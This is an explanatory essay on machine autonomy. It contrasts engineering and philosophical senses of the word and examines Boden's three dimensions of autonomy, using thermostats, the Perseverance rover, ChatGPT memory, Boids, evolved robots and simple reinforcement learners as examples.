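# Machine autonomy: whether learning from the environment makes a system an autonomous agent, and what reflection adds

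## What "autonomous" means when it is said of a machine

Machine autonomy is the degree to which a machine itself, rather than its designer or operator, governs what it does. Engineers have long built machines that work without supervision, and many current machines also change their behavior with experience. Philosophers use the word "autonomy", from the Greek for "self" and "law", in an older and stricter sense that they mostly reserve for persons. Does a machine become autonomous by learning from its surroundings? Would it become more autonomous if it could also examine and revise its own workings? The answers depend partly on facts about machines and partly on which sense of the word is meant.

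A thermostat is about the simplest machine that anyone has called autonomous. It measures a room's temperature, compares the reading with a setting and switches the heating on or off, unattended. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) defined an autonomous agent and found that a thermostat met every condition. They accepted this result, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes".

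NASA's Perseverance rover has a harder job because nobody can steer it live. Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes about twelve minutes to arrive. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built the rover, plan each day's activities. While it drives, its software scans up to 15 metres ahead for hazards, checks the terrain under each wheel and picks a path within areas that human operators have marked. More than 90% of the rover's journey has relied on this kind of driving, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025).

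The chatbot ChatGPT can carry information over from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through a user's past chats and writes a running summary that later chats draw on. The process also revises the summary as time passes. For example, it changes a note that the user is going to Singapore in July into a note that the user went, once the trip is over.

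The thermostat, the rover and the chatbot are alike only in that nobody directs them step by step. The thermostat applies one rule unattended. The rover selects the means to a goal that people chose. The chatbot's present behaviour results partly from its own past.

### Three senses of the word

Engineers usually call a machine autonomous when it has *operational independence*, meaning it works without a person directing each step. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) defines autonomy as the ability to "achieve goals while operating independently of external control", and adds that making a system adaptive or "smart" is not the main purpose. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, similarly define an autonomous system as a machine that, once someone has activated it, can pursue processes that further a human's goal without human input at the time. This is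 a low standard, and they point out that even landmines meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without further intervention.

A system has *self-determination* to the extent that its present state depends on its own earlier states, and not only on what its surroundings are doing to it now. Even a thermostat has a little of this. If it switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, then at 20 degrees the room temperature alone doesn't determine whether the heating is running; that also depends on whether it was running a moment ago. The philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard used a related but more ambitious idea in a definition they proposed in 2022, which Lundgren and Wood quote and reject. The definition requires an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal without another agent's direct intervention.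 It also allows for agents that change their own transition rules, which fix which state follows which.

The third sense is *self-governance*, which goes back to Immanuel Kant. A self-governing being acts on principles that it endorses as its own. Kant also required that every rational being could adopt those principles as law. Working unattended or having a history is not enough for self-governance. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, call it a very advanced form of autonomy and think that it presupposes some form of consciousness, so they leave it out of their model of agency. Their middle position is what they call authentic autonomy, in which an individual's conduct reflects what that individual has lived through and learned. A cat that has taken to pushing glasses off tables has this autonomy, but they argue that a single-celled organism that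 responds to light as its whole species does lacks it.

Something can have a lot of autonomy in one of these senses and little in another. The landmine has operational independence but almost no self-determination. A patient who follows a strict medical regime under constant supervision has little operational independence but may well endorse every rule. A chatbot that waits for a prompt before each reply has less operational independence than the rover, although more of its behaviour may trace back to its own record of the past.

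### The automatic and the autonomous

Some philosophers reject the engineers' usage. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, attributes to Julian Nida-Rümelin and Markus Gabriel the complaint that it blurs autonomy and automaticity. "Autonomy" and "automaton" both begin with the Greek for "self", but Spiegel links the rest of the first word to law and the rest of the second to movement. On this view, an autonomous being prescribes the rules of its own action, while an automaton moves by itself according to rules set by somebody else. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply the same test to Mars rovers. A rover does astonishing things by itself, but whether and how it explores is not up to the rover.

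The complaint is fair to some engineers and less so to others. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, surveyed how researchers in robotics and artificial life used the word and found that the loosest uses applied it even to a robot under remote control. Other uses required only that the machine carry its own power and computing on board. None of these uses excludes a machine whose every move the designer specified in advance. Nolfi and Floreano, two roboticists quoted in the survey, had already made the same complaint, objecting that such a machine can "hardly be said to be autonomous".

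In slides on autonomous systems, NASA (2018) describes automation as the operation of a device that replaces human labour but still needs command and control, for instance a pre-planned set of instructions. Autonomy requires self-directedness and self-sufficiency as well. NASA therefore counts a machine as autonomous if it works out for itself how to reach a goal, whereas Nida-Rümelin and Gabriel deny autonomy to a machine whose goal and rules come from outside, however cleverly it finds its way. Perseverance meets NASA's requirement but not theirs, which is why it can be a standard example of autonomy in the engineering literature and of its absence in the philosophical one. Some engineers have preferred to drop the word. The *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Panel (RPASP) Working Paper* acknowledges the confusion and recommends that the panel deal only with automation, described task by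 task.

Machines that learn make it harder to draw a boundary between autonomous and non-autonomous systems, whether the standard for autonomy is high or low. Spiegel observes that learning algorithms run quite independently of their programmers and users, and are more autonomous than an automaton such as a coffee machine. She concludes that the boundary is fluid.

### Agents, environments, adaptation and learning

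The word "agent" also has two meanings. In the standard textbook of artificial intelligence, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, complains that the book assumes that artificial systems can act. Philosophers want to know what separates something an agent does from something that happens to it, such as its hand rising because a magnetic pulse has stimulated its brain. Many also require an agent to have intentions, or goals that it has weighed for itself.

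Franklin and Graesser pointed out that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every computer program is an agent. They therefore required that a system act over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and in a way that affects what it will sense later. A payroll program fails because it runs once and stops, and its output does not normally alter its next input. A thermostat passes because the heat it turns on changes the next reading. The requirement that a system have its own agenda is weaker than it sounds, because Franklin and Graesser count goals that a designer built in as the system's own, and whether such goals should count is one of the points in dispute.

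The safest starting point is the thin notion of an *agent* as a system that senses an environment and acts on it. Its *environment* is whatever is outside the system and supplies its inputs or receives its effects. *Adaptation* is any lasting change in a system that makes its behaviour fit its environment better, and *learning* is adaptation that comes from the individual system's own experience. A thermostat that switches on when the room cools is reacting, because it has not changed in any lasting way. If the manufacturer sends it a better program for cold climates, it has adapted without learning. If it records when the household gets up and starts heating half an hour earlier, it has learned. Usage varies, however. NASA's taxonomy counts knowledge from other systems' experiences under "learning and adapting", so a rover using a fault model built from another rover's breakdowns would qualify.

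### How machines learn

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step the system is in some *state* s, a description of its situation, and takes an *action* a. The environment then moves to a new state and the system receives a *reward*, which is a number. The system's *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The system learns by adjusting its policy to raise the expected total of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. For a heating controller, the state might be the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the hour, the actions might be turning the heating on or off, and the reward might be a penalty for discomfort plus a penalty for fuel use. The controller tries different actions, including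 some whose results it cannot yet predict, and actions that led to better totals become more probable. It can learn when to start heating on a cold morning without being told, but a person wrote the reward, and in many applications the policy stops changing once training is over.

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probabilities depend on the network's *weights*, the numbers inside it, which often run to many billions. Training starts from random weights. The training program gives the network existing text, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this across an enormous body of writing. Further training, often reinforcement learning with rewards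 for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, turns the text predictor into a chatbot. After that the weights normally stay fixed. To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Apart from the weights, the model can use only its *context*, which consists of the conversation so far, any instructions, and any notes that the surrounding software has retrieved.

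A conversation can thus change a chatbot's later behaviour in two ways. First, ChatGPT keeps a summary of the user and adds it to the context of that user's later chats, which affects them without changing the model's weights. Second, OpenAI may train on the conversation. *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that, on personal accounts, the company may use chats to improve its models if the user has left a separate setting, "Improve the model for everyone", on. Whether the first way counts as learning depends on whether the system includes the stored summary, since the network itself does not change.

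The rover poses the same problem of where the system ends. In December 2025 it drove 210 metres one day and 246 metres two days later, following waypoints that Anthropic's Claude models had chosen from orbital images, a job that human planners normally do. Engineers checked the commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The vehicle on Mars followed waypoints from Earth as it always had, so it was no more independent than before, but the larger system of rover and planning software was more independent.

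### Two questions, and two ways of asking them

Learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for autonomy in the sense of operational independence. A landmine works without an operator but learns nothing, and a system can keep learning while an operator approves each of its actions. Lundgren and Wood also give a reason to leave learning out of the definition of an autonomous weapon. A weapon that rewrote its own program in the field could hardly pass legally required testing, so a definition that required learning would settle the legal debate in advance.

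Whether learning gives a system self-determination is a more open question. A system that learns seems bound to gain some, because its present behaviour depends on its past, but that past consists largely of what the environment supplied and what a designer chose to reward. AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned to do so from data, yet van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deny that it is up to AlphaFold whether to predict them.

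Reflection means representing and evaluating one's own aims, reasons or processes in a way that can change them. Self-governance seems to require it, because nobody can endorse a principle without representing it in some way. Many machines monitor themselves without reflecting in this sense. A rover that estimates the health of its battery and drives less that day is monitoring part of itself, but it does not evaluate whether driving is worthwhile. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, made the capacity to reflect on one's inner mechanisms one of three dimensions along which autonomy can vary.

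Describing autonomy in terms of dimensions treats it as a matter of degree. We can then say that a machine is more autonomous than before by comparing the two on a scale, but to say whether it is autonomous at all, we need a threshold and a reason for putting it there. Physics gives us a threshold for the temperature at which water boils, but nothing comparable fixes the height at which a person becomes tall. If autonomy is like height, learning might make a machine more autonomous year after year without anyone being able to name the day it became autonomous.

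Froese and colleagues agree with Boden's statement that autonomy "is not an all-or-nothing property". They think this is clearly true of behaviour but are less sure about constitutive autonomy, the property of a system, such as a living cell, that produces and maintains itself as a distinct unit. The biologist Francisco Varela held that a system either has that kind of organisation or lacks it. The trade publication eVTOL News insists that "autonomous" is binary, since for any given task an actor either has supervision or does not. This conflicts less with Boden's view than it appears to, because one can class each stretch of Perseverance's route as autonomous or not and then add up the autonomous stretches to get the figure of more than 90%, which is a matter of degree.

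Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil still want a threshold for agency, for a practical reason. They argue that people rely on machines but trust agents, and that people must decide either to keep a fail-safe or to remove it. The argument has force, but it shows only that people need a line, and where they draw it may depend largely on their purposes. Britain's Ministry of Defence once reserved the term "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the definition was written for that purpose.

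## Boden's three dimensions of autonomy

Boden proposed the three dimensions to reconcile two beliefs about control that she found among researchers in artificial intelligence. One is that a creature has less autonomy the more its surroundings determine what it does. The other is that a creature that carries out a plan fixed in advance is a mere puppet, even if its surroundings hardly affect it. In *Autonomy and Artificiality*, a report that became a book chapter in 1996, Boden (1993) argued that the two beliefs are compatible.

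The report opens with the writer Studs Terkel's interviews with American workers. A spot welder said he was a machine, a bank teller felt caged, and many of the workers said "I'm a robot". Boden thought people who believe they are mere machines may start to behave like machines, so it matters in practice whether science implies that they are.

### The ant and the puppet

The psychologist B. F. Skinner held that the environment, not "autonomous man", controls behaviour. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, came close to the same view in *The Psychology of Thinking*, where he describes an ant walking home across a beach. The ant turns aside to ease its climb up a small dune and goes round a pebble, leaving a path that looks complicated when drawn on paper. Simon attributed this complexity to the surface of the beach. The ant knows roughly where home is and deals with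 each obstacle as it meets it, and a machine of the same size with a few similar rules might leave much the same track. Simon then defended the same hypothesis about human thinking.

Most of Simon's colleagues took the opposite approach and built robots that planned their actions ahead of time from an internal model of their world, usually a flat floor with a few plain blocks on it. An unforeseen detail could make one of these classical robots halt or keep repeating a useless movement. By the early 1990s, researchers in situated robotics had given up detailed plans and built insect-like robots whose physical structure made them respond suitably to whatever they met. They called these robots autonomous because no programmer's plan was directing them. Simon's ant responded to its surroundings in much the same way, but it had served as an argument against autonomy.

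Boden's solution was that autonomy "has several dimensions, and many gradations". The dimensions have only numbers in the original, but descriptive names make them easier to follow:

- *History-dependence* is the extent to which a system responds through inner mechanisms that its own past has shaped, and not just to the present state of the world.
- *Self-generation* is the extent to which the controlling mechanisms arose from the system itself, without anyone imposing them from outside.
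- *Reflection and modification* is the extent to which the system can reflect on the mechanisms that direct it, or change them selectively to suit its general interests or the problem it faces.

On this account, both beliefs were partly right. The ant's behavior on the beach depends little on its history, since the next pebble largely determines its next move. Programmers supplied the classical robot's planning methods, so little of its control is self-generated.

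### What each dimension covers

When two dogs from one litter meet the same stranger, one may back away because a stranger once hurt it, which makes its response history-dependent. The more a creature's past differs from that of others, the more individual its behaviour will appear. Boden added that the mechanism behind such a response need not include any explicit representation of a goal or a future state, so the account did not have to settle the long dispute about whether animals have such representations.

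A system's dependence on its history counts towards its autonomy only if the record of that history is part of the system. Simon preferred to treat a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts. On that view, the frightened dog is still responding to its environment, part of which is in its head. Boden treated memory as part of the creature. This choice greatly affects how much autonomy we attribute to a machine that stores its records separately from the mechanism that uses them.

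Self-generation requires behaviour that emerges from a self-organising process and that no designer deliberately built in. Boden admitted that this may seem the same as history-dependence, because a mechanism shaped by experience reflects one individual's past. But a system can depend on its history without being self-generating if a designer has decided in advance what experience will do. The thermostat that learns when the household gets up depends on its history, but its manufacturer specified what it would record and how it would use the record.

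A simulated flock is the standard example of *emergent* behaviour, which results from the interaction of parts whose own rules do not mention it. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, Reynolds (1987) wanted to animate birds without plotting a path for each one. Every simulated bird, or Boid, follows three rules in order of priority: avoid colliding with nearby flockmates, match their velocity, and stay close to them. Boids that start near one another soon move as a group. When the flock meets an obstacle, it divides to go round it and can re-form on the far side. Boden pointed out that no individual bird divides in half, and no bird has any notion of the flock. "Dividing" describes only the flock, even though the rules for single Boids fully explain it.

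Boden's other example came from robots at the University of Sussex. In *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993) argued that interesting robots might soon be too complicated to design by hand, and proposed evolving their control systems with a genetic algorithm. A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidate solutions, then makes a new population by combining the better ones and adding random changes.

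Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992), in *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers*, took apart two of the results. The simulated robot had two light sensors, four whiskers and two bumpers, and it moved about a round arena with black walls. Its controller was a small network of artificial neurons. Each population began with 60 random designs, and every design had eight trials from random starting points. Its score on a trial was

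E = Σ exp(−s d²),

where the sum runs over the moments of the trial, d is the robot's distance from the centre of the arena, and s sets how fast the credit falls away with distance. Only the worst of the eight scores counted. After 100 generations the best robot drove from the edge to the centre and stayed there, spinning on the spot. The formula rewards position and does not mention sight, but the robots had come to steer by sight. Some units that had started out as inputs for touch were now relaying signals from the light sensors. Boden described similar surprises, in which a robot that had no need of its whiskers lost the connections to them, and a robot with a very simple task lost the use of one eye.

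Boden also distinguished emergence that people can understand from emergence that they can only explain. Flocking is *intelligible*, because anyone who knows the three rules can see why a flock results. Boden's example of the *unintelligible* kind is a program that evolves pictures, described in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991). The computer displays a grid of images, each calculated from a formula. A person picks one or two, and the computer produces the next grid by altering or combining their formulas, for instance by replacing an absolute value with a cosine. After ten to forty generations, formulas five or six lines long can produce images that nobody expected. Users can read the whole formula, but Sims found that they "usually stop attempting to understand" how it makes the picture.

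Boden thought that a hard human decision might be like one of these images. We might be unable to explain the outcome even with a complete list of the thoughts and associations that led to it. So a mechanistic explanation of people would not make them predictable. This answers the welder's worry, but it gives us no way to measure autonomy, because whether a formula is intelligible depends partly on the reader. Sims could have worked out what was happening by making one change at a time, as Boden remarked, but the picture would have been just as self-generated.

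Genetic algorithms modify their own rules and keep the changes that work, but Boden argued that their mutations and selections imitate biological evolution, not conscious reflection. Sims's program, for example, makes random changes, and a person then chooses among the results. A painter who sees that a sky is too dark can lighten it, but the program doesn't represent what was wrong with a rejected picture, so it can't use that fault to guide the next attempt.

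Boden accepted only for the sake of argument the common assumption that conscious deliberation is the crux of human autonomy, noting evidence that conscious thoughts direct behaviour less than we suppose. The classical planning programs that the insect-like robots had displaced serve here as a model of deliberation. Boden held that consciousness involves reflection at one level on processes at a lower level, and these programs did at least work on several levels. Boden also drew on developmental psychology, which suggests that children gain flexible control of a skill by repeatedly re-describing it to themselves, and linked this to creativity. Someone who changes the rules of a way of thinking can have ideas that the old rules could never have produced. No single tradition in artificial intelligence did well on all three dimensions, since the best cases of self-generation came from the artificial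 insects and the best hints about reflection came from the planning programs.

### Four systems compared

Boden did not score particular systems, but the definitions are clear enough to place some of them roughly.

| System | History-dependence | Self-generation | Reflection and modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Very low: only whether the heating is already on | None: the maker chose the rule and the owner chose the setting | None |
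| Boid | Low: its position and velocity carry over from moment to moment | None in the Boid, some in the flock | None, or very little |
| Evolved robot | Low: recent signals still circulate in its network | Intermediate: nobody designed the network, but people set the test that it had to pass | None while it runs |
| Deliberating person | High: a lifetime of experience | High but incomplete: genes, upbringing and language all contribute | High, with gaps |

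A Boid has simulated momentum, so two Boids in the same spot can move differently if they arrived at different speeds. It retains nothing else from its past, so a Boid that has dodged a hundred pillars is no better at dodging the next one. Reynolds wrote its rules and could also steer the whole flock by scripting the movement of a target. Any self-generation belongs to the flock, so the flock and its members differ in how autonomous they are.

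The evolved robot raises the same problem. Cliff and colleagues gave every connection in its network the same fixed strength, so nothing that happens to the robot changes its wiring. Delayed loops in the network let its response to light depend on the last few moments, but each trial starts with the network silent. The population adapted over 100 generations without any individual robot learning anything. In their 1993 paper, Cliff and colleagues described their early controllers as hard-wired and put off work on adaptation within a robot's lifetime and on self-organising systems, meaning those that organise themselves from a blank slate during their own lives. The robot gets its controller much as an insect inherits a nervous system, so no engineer imposed the details, but the robot did not generate them either. Boden's contrast between "self-generated" and "externally imposed" does not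 obviously cover a mechanism that is neither.

The person could be a nurse deciding whether to report a colleague's mistake. She remembers what happened the last time she reported one, so her response depends on her history. Over the years she has developed a habit of avoiding quarrels, which nobody taught her. She now notices the habit, judges it a poor reason for keeping quiet about a patient's safety, and sets it aside. She still falls short of the top of every scale. Part of her conscience came from her parents and training, and Boden doubted that anyone can know more than a fraction of the ideas that influence such a choice.

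### Ranking systems, and what counts as reflection

The nurse is more autonomous than the thermostat because she ranks higher on all three dimensions. Most comparisons are harder. For example, the thermostat that learns when the household gets up has more history-dependence than the evolved robot but less self-generation, and Boden gave no rule for weighing one dimension against the other.

Scoring the dimensions would not help without a rule for combining them. Suppose one system scores 8, 1 and 1, while another scores 3 on all three. Adding the scores puts the first system ahead by 10 to 9, but multiplying them puts the second ahead by 27 to 8. Addition suits someone who thinks a long history can make up for a lack of reflection, while multiplication suits someone who thinks a system with no reflection at all has no autonomy. Choosing between them requires deciding what autonomy is. Boden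 also set no threshold for being autonomous at all. Even the claim that a machine has gained autonomy by learning is safe only if the machine lost nothing on the other dimensions.

Boden's summary of the account also requires that behaviour be "nicely responsive to the specific problem-situation", a condition missing from the list of dimensions. The condition is necessary because if distance from the environment were all that mattered, a delusion would make a man more autonomous. His behaviour would come from inner mechanisms that have a long history and that he largely produced himself, and the facts would hardly affect it.

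The wording of the last dimension is more problematic because it combines two abilities that a system can have separately. Boden asks how far a system's directing mechanisms can be "reflected upon, and/or selectively modified". A woman who is afraid of flying may know exactly how the fear began, judge it groundless and still be unable to board the plane. A genetic algorithm modifies rules without reflecting on them. Even a Boid might qualify on a generous reading. Reynolds limited each Boid's acceleration and allocated it to the most urgent rule first, so a Boid about to hit a wall briefly stops responding to its neighbours. The order of priority can also change with conditions, which is a selective adjustment to the current problem, although nothing in the Boid evaluates a rule.

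If either ability is enough, then, the dimension includes systems that Boden meant to exclude. A stricter reading, on which modification counts only when it results from the system's evaluation of its own mechanisms, fits the rest of the report better. This seems to be the meaning of "reflexively modifiable by wider concerns" in the summary. On this reading, the frightened flyer can modify most of her motives, but not one of them, by evaluating them.

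### Whether emergence is enough

If emergence were enough for self-generation, a great many things would be self-generating to some degree, including traffic jams. A jam can form on an open road because drivers brake a little too hard, and it can drift backwards while every car in it moves forwards. Drivers don't intend the jam, and it isn't part of any rule they follow. It is emergent, but hardly anyone would say that it governs itself.

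Requiring that the designer did not foresee the behaviour would not help. Reynolds was often surprised by the Boids, and joked that they seemed "to have a mind of their own". But the way a flock parts round an obstacle, which Boden used to illustrate emergence, was a design requirement, because real flocks split. A rule about staying near one's neighbours allows this, while rules that pull every bird towards one central point or a leader do not. The flock would be neither more nor less self-generated if its splitting had been a surprise.

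Barandiaran and Moreno, quoted by Froese and colleagues, set a more demanding standard. Self-organisation occurs when the activity of a system's small parts produces at least one large-scale constraint on the system. Autonomy, they argue, requires an open-ended process in which the system generates more and more of its own constraints. A flock is self-organised, because its common heading limits where each member can go, but it does badly on the test for autonomy. Reynolds observed that a simulated flock left to itself settles into a steady state and "becomes rather sterile". The interesting motion comes from obstacles, and Reynolds suggested that the complexity of real flocks might be due largely to their natural surroundings. Simon explained the ant's path in the same way.

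Boden offered a partial reply. Once a flock exists, some creature may come to perceive it as a flock and act on that perception. Further patterns can then arise on top of the first, and with each level the environment's influence becomes less direct. This is close to what Barandiaran and Moreno ask for. However, Boden conceded that the computer models of the time did not allow new powers of perception to appear in this way, so the reply describes a kind of machine nobody had yet built.

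Others have an even stricter requirement, constitutive autonomy, which is the self-production of a living cell. According to the *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), some theorists tie autonomy to metabolism and so tend to deny it to present machines, while others allow for artificial kinds of self-maintenance. Boden's dimension concerns where a controlling mechanism came from, so a robot could do well on it even if it depended on a technician for every repair.

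### The lack of operational criteria

Froese and colleagues called Boden's summary "a good guideline" but complained that nobody had devised precise operational criteria for measuring the gradations, meaning procedures that would give two observers the same answer about the same system. They blamed the field's vocabulary, in which words such as "stability", "flexibility" and "goal generation" were undefined or ambiguous. One remedy they mentioned was to measure stability by how long a system takes to return to its earlier state after a disturbance. An experimenter could push the evolved robot away from the centre of the arena and time its return. But a heated room also returns to its set temperature after someone opens a window, and the timing does not show who or what produced the mechanism.

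The complaint does not apply equally to all three dimensions. History-dependence looks testable, since one could run two copies of a machine in different surroundings for a month, then put both in the same situation and compare what they do. Self-generation is harder to test because systems with quite different origins can behave alike. The two best Sussex robots came from separate populations and behaved almost identically, although Cliff and colleagues found that their networks and light-sensor arrangements were strikingly different. An engineer could presumably have written another controller that drives to the centre, and nobody could tell by watching which robot had a designer. A test of self-generation therefore has to examine how the mechanism came about. A test of reflection would have to show that an evaluation caused a change, which also takes more than watching the machine's behaviour.

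Boden returned to the subject in *Autonomy: What is it?* (2008), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *BioSystems*. By then autonomy was a "buzz-word" in artificial life and most people approved of it, but Boden thought that neither its popularity nor this approval had made the concept clearer, and warned readers not to expect the contributors' clarifications to agree. In *What is autonomy?* (2008), a blog post about the article, Baxter reported that Boden treated autonomy as a kind of independence and kept the three dimensions. Boden added a discussion of self-organisation, which covers both the spontaneous appearance of order and its maintenance. Boden also credited classical artificial intelligence with describing aspects of autonomy and agency that artificial life had missed by concentrating on lower-level processes. Boden offered no final definition, and Baxter suspected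 that this might do more good than harm.

In the same issue, *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective* (2008) proposed a tentative numerical measure and noted that such proposals were surprisingly rare. *Embodied cognition and circular causality* cites Boden on how hard the concept is to pin down, then for convenience defines autonomy more simply as the degree to which the environment does not determine a system's behaviour, "and, thus, the degree to which a system determines its own goals". The second part does not follow from the first, as Boden's distinction between history-dependence and self-generation shows. For example, the surroundings of a clock in a sealed case have almost no effect on it from one hour to the next, but the clockmaker decided what it would do.

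## How learning changes what controls behaviour

Whether learning makes a machine more autonomous depends partly on which part of the machine changes with experience, and partly on who decided how it would change. A clock in a sealed case runs the same way whatever happens in the room, but most machines keep some trace of what happens to them. The trace may be a temporary state that disappears when the machine loses power, or a lasting change in the machinery that turns inputs into actions.

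### What experience can change

Machines fall into four groups according to what experience alters in them:

- *Nothing.* The machine has a fixed reaction, a = f(x), in which the action a depends only on the present input x. A doorbell responds to the thousandth press exactly as it did to the first.
- *A temporary state.* The action also depends on a record s of recent events, so that a = f(x, s), and later events overwrite the record. A lift stores the floors that people have asked for and deletes each request when it gets there.
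- *Stored parameters.* The function f contains numbers that experience adjusts, and each adjustment lasts until further experience changes it. The thermostat that learns when a household gets up belongs here.
- *The learning rule.* Experience also changes the procedure that adjusts the parameters. A machine whose rewards have proved erratic might come to correct its estimates in smaller steps.

The wiring of the evolved Sussex robots stays fixed while they run, so only their temporary state changes. Boden described an arrangement that comes a little closer to learning. Engineers build a physical robot from an evolved design, let it roam a real environment, and feed its successes and failures back into the simulation. The robot's experience then affects its successors, but not the robot itself. A genetic algorithm can also produce new rules of behaviour indefinitely while its learning rule,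 the procedures for mutation and selection, stays as the programmer wrote it.

A reinforcement learner changes its parameters during training. If its owner switches off updating, the parameters still reflect past experience, but new experience no longer affects them. A language model's parameters are normally fixed in this way while it is in use, and its context is a temporary state.

A temporary state can nevertheless give a system a new skill. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil imagine a language model that has never been exposed to multiplication. A user begins the context with an instruction on how to multiply by repeated addition, and the model can now multiply. Its weights have not changed, and it loses the skill if the user deletes the instruction. ChatGPT's stored notes are harder to classify because they outlast the conversation, as parameters do, but enter the network as text.

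Some machines also change their own learning rule. *Autonomous Industrial Management via Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Espinosa Leal, Westerlund and Chapman (2019), mentions a method that learns the learning procedure itself. An outer process tries different ways of adjusting an inner learner's parameters, and its reward depends on how fast the inner learner improves. People still supply the outer process's updating rule and define its reward. If another level were added on top, people would have to supply the rule and reward for that level instead.

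### Two learners that start out the same

Suppose a designer builds two identical machines that repeatedly come to a junction and go left or right. Each machine stores an estimate, Q, of what each direction is worth. It takes the direction with the higher estimate and picks at random if they are equal. All the estimates start at 0.4. After each choice, the machine updates the estimate for the direction it took:

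Q ← Q + 0.5(r − Q),

where r is the reward that followed. The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate, and the machine corrects half of it.

Both machines happen to try left. One receives a reward of 1, so its estimate for left rises to 0.4 + 0.5(1 − 0.4) = 0.7. The other receives 0, so its estimate falls to 0.4 + 0.5(0 − 0.4) = 0.2. Both machines' estimates for right stay at 0.4. When they next come to the junction, the first goes left and the second goes right. Since they have the same design and face the same situation, only their pasts can explain why they act differently.

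Applying the update n times to one direction gives

Qₙ = Q₀/2ⁿ + r₁/2ⁿ + r₂/2ⁿ⁻¹ + … + rₙ/2.

The weight of the designer's starting value, Q₀, halves after every choice. After five choices it is 1/32, and the machine's own rewards account for the rest. In this respect, experience takes over from the designer. But the formula never changes. The designer chose to correct half of each error, and also chose what would count as a reward.

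Learning makes individuals differ when their experiences differ, but it can also make them alike again. After their first choice, the two machines' estimates for left are 0.5 apart. If both then received the same rewards for going left, the gap would halve each time and would be below 0.001 after nine more choices.

### The case that learning confers autonomy

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) called a system autonomous "to the extent that its behavior is determined by its own experience". They noted that this is a stronger sense than freedom from immediate human control. Their example is a clock whose owner flies from California to Australia. If the manufacturer foresaw the trip, it could build in a mechanism to move the hands by six hours on the right day. The clock would then show the correct time, but the intelligence would seem to belong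 to the clock's designer.

Russell and Norvig also argued for learning on practical grounds. A machine that relies on built-in assumptions works only while those assumptions hold. A dung beetle, for example, fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance to its nest. If it loses the ball on the way, it still goes through the motions of plugging the entrance. Russell and Norvig thought a machine should start with some knowledge, since without any it would have to act at random. Evolution gives animals enough reflexes to survive until they have learned something, and a designer can likewise give a machine enough knowledge to act on until it has learned more.

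By this criterion, the machines at the junction gain autonomy as the weight of Q₀ shrinks. However, Russell and Norvig deny all autonomy to a machine that looks up its actions in a table written in advance, with an entry for every possible sequence of inputs, even though its behaviour depends on its entire input history. They estimate that the table for chess would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. They also point out that such a table can describe any agent. A table for the two learners would include the entries "went left, received 1: go left" and "went left, received 0: go right", and a machine that followed it would behave just as they do.

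If the learners have some autonomy and the table-driven machine has none, the difference must be where their responses came from. Somebody chose each entry in the table, whereas the designer of the learners wrote a procedure and events determined the estimates. So a criterion that seems to be about Boden's history-dependence also relies on self-generation. In machines this small the difference is slight, since anyone who writes the updating rule can immediately see what it will do with a reward of 0.

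Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, finds two requirements that recur in debates about autonomous AI. The programmer must not have fully specified how the system gets from input to output, and the system must have learned some of this itself. Schuster applies these requirements to programs that can decline to answer, such as one that labels tumours as benign or malignant but can withhold a label. The programmer might add a separate rule that withholds any label with less than 90% confidence. Or the program might learn when to withhold a label, because training penalises a wrong label more than a withheld one. Schuster argues that the program with the added rule abstains less autonomously than it predicts, while the second program does both with equal autonomy.

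This refinement is useful because it ties autonomy to particular abilities. Learning to recognise tumours does not give a machine control over when to abstain from labelling. Even for the program that learned to abstain, someone decided how heavily to penalise a wrong label. Schuster claims only that such a program meets a minimum standard. Johnson and Verdicchio, whom Schuster quotes, are also cautious, and write that learning can help in "seeming to expand" a machine's autonomy.

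The philosopher Thomas Müller and the physicist Hans Briegel defend a bolder claim, which Schuster quotes: "free agents have to be learning agents". They were answering the old objection to free will that if nothing beforehand determines what a person does, the action looks like an accident rather than something the person did. Müller and Briegel (2018) reply with projective simulation, a model of a learning machine that makes deliberate use of chance.

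The machine's memory is a network of fragments of past experience. An input starts a random walk from fragment to fragment, which ends when it reaches one that triggers an action. The stronger the link between two fragments, the more likely the walk is to follow it. A reward strengthens the links that led to the action. If two links both start at strength 1, the walk takes each of them half the time. If a reward then raises one link to 2, the walk takes it two times out of three. The walk is still random, but its probabilities now depend on the machine's past. According to Schuster's account of their view, an agent's learning history becomes part of its identity and explains its behaviour, which is why we can attribute the action to the agent.

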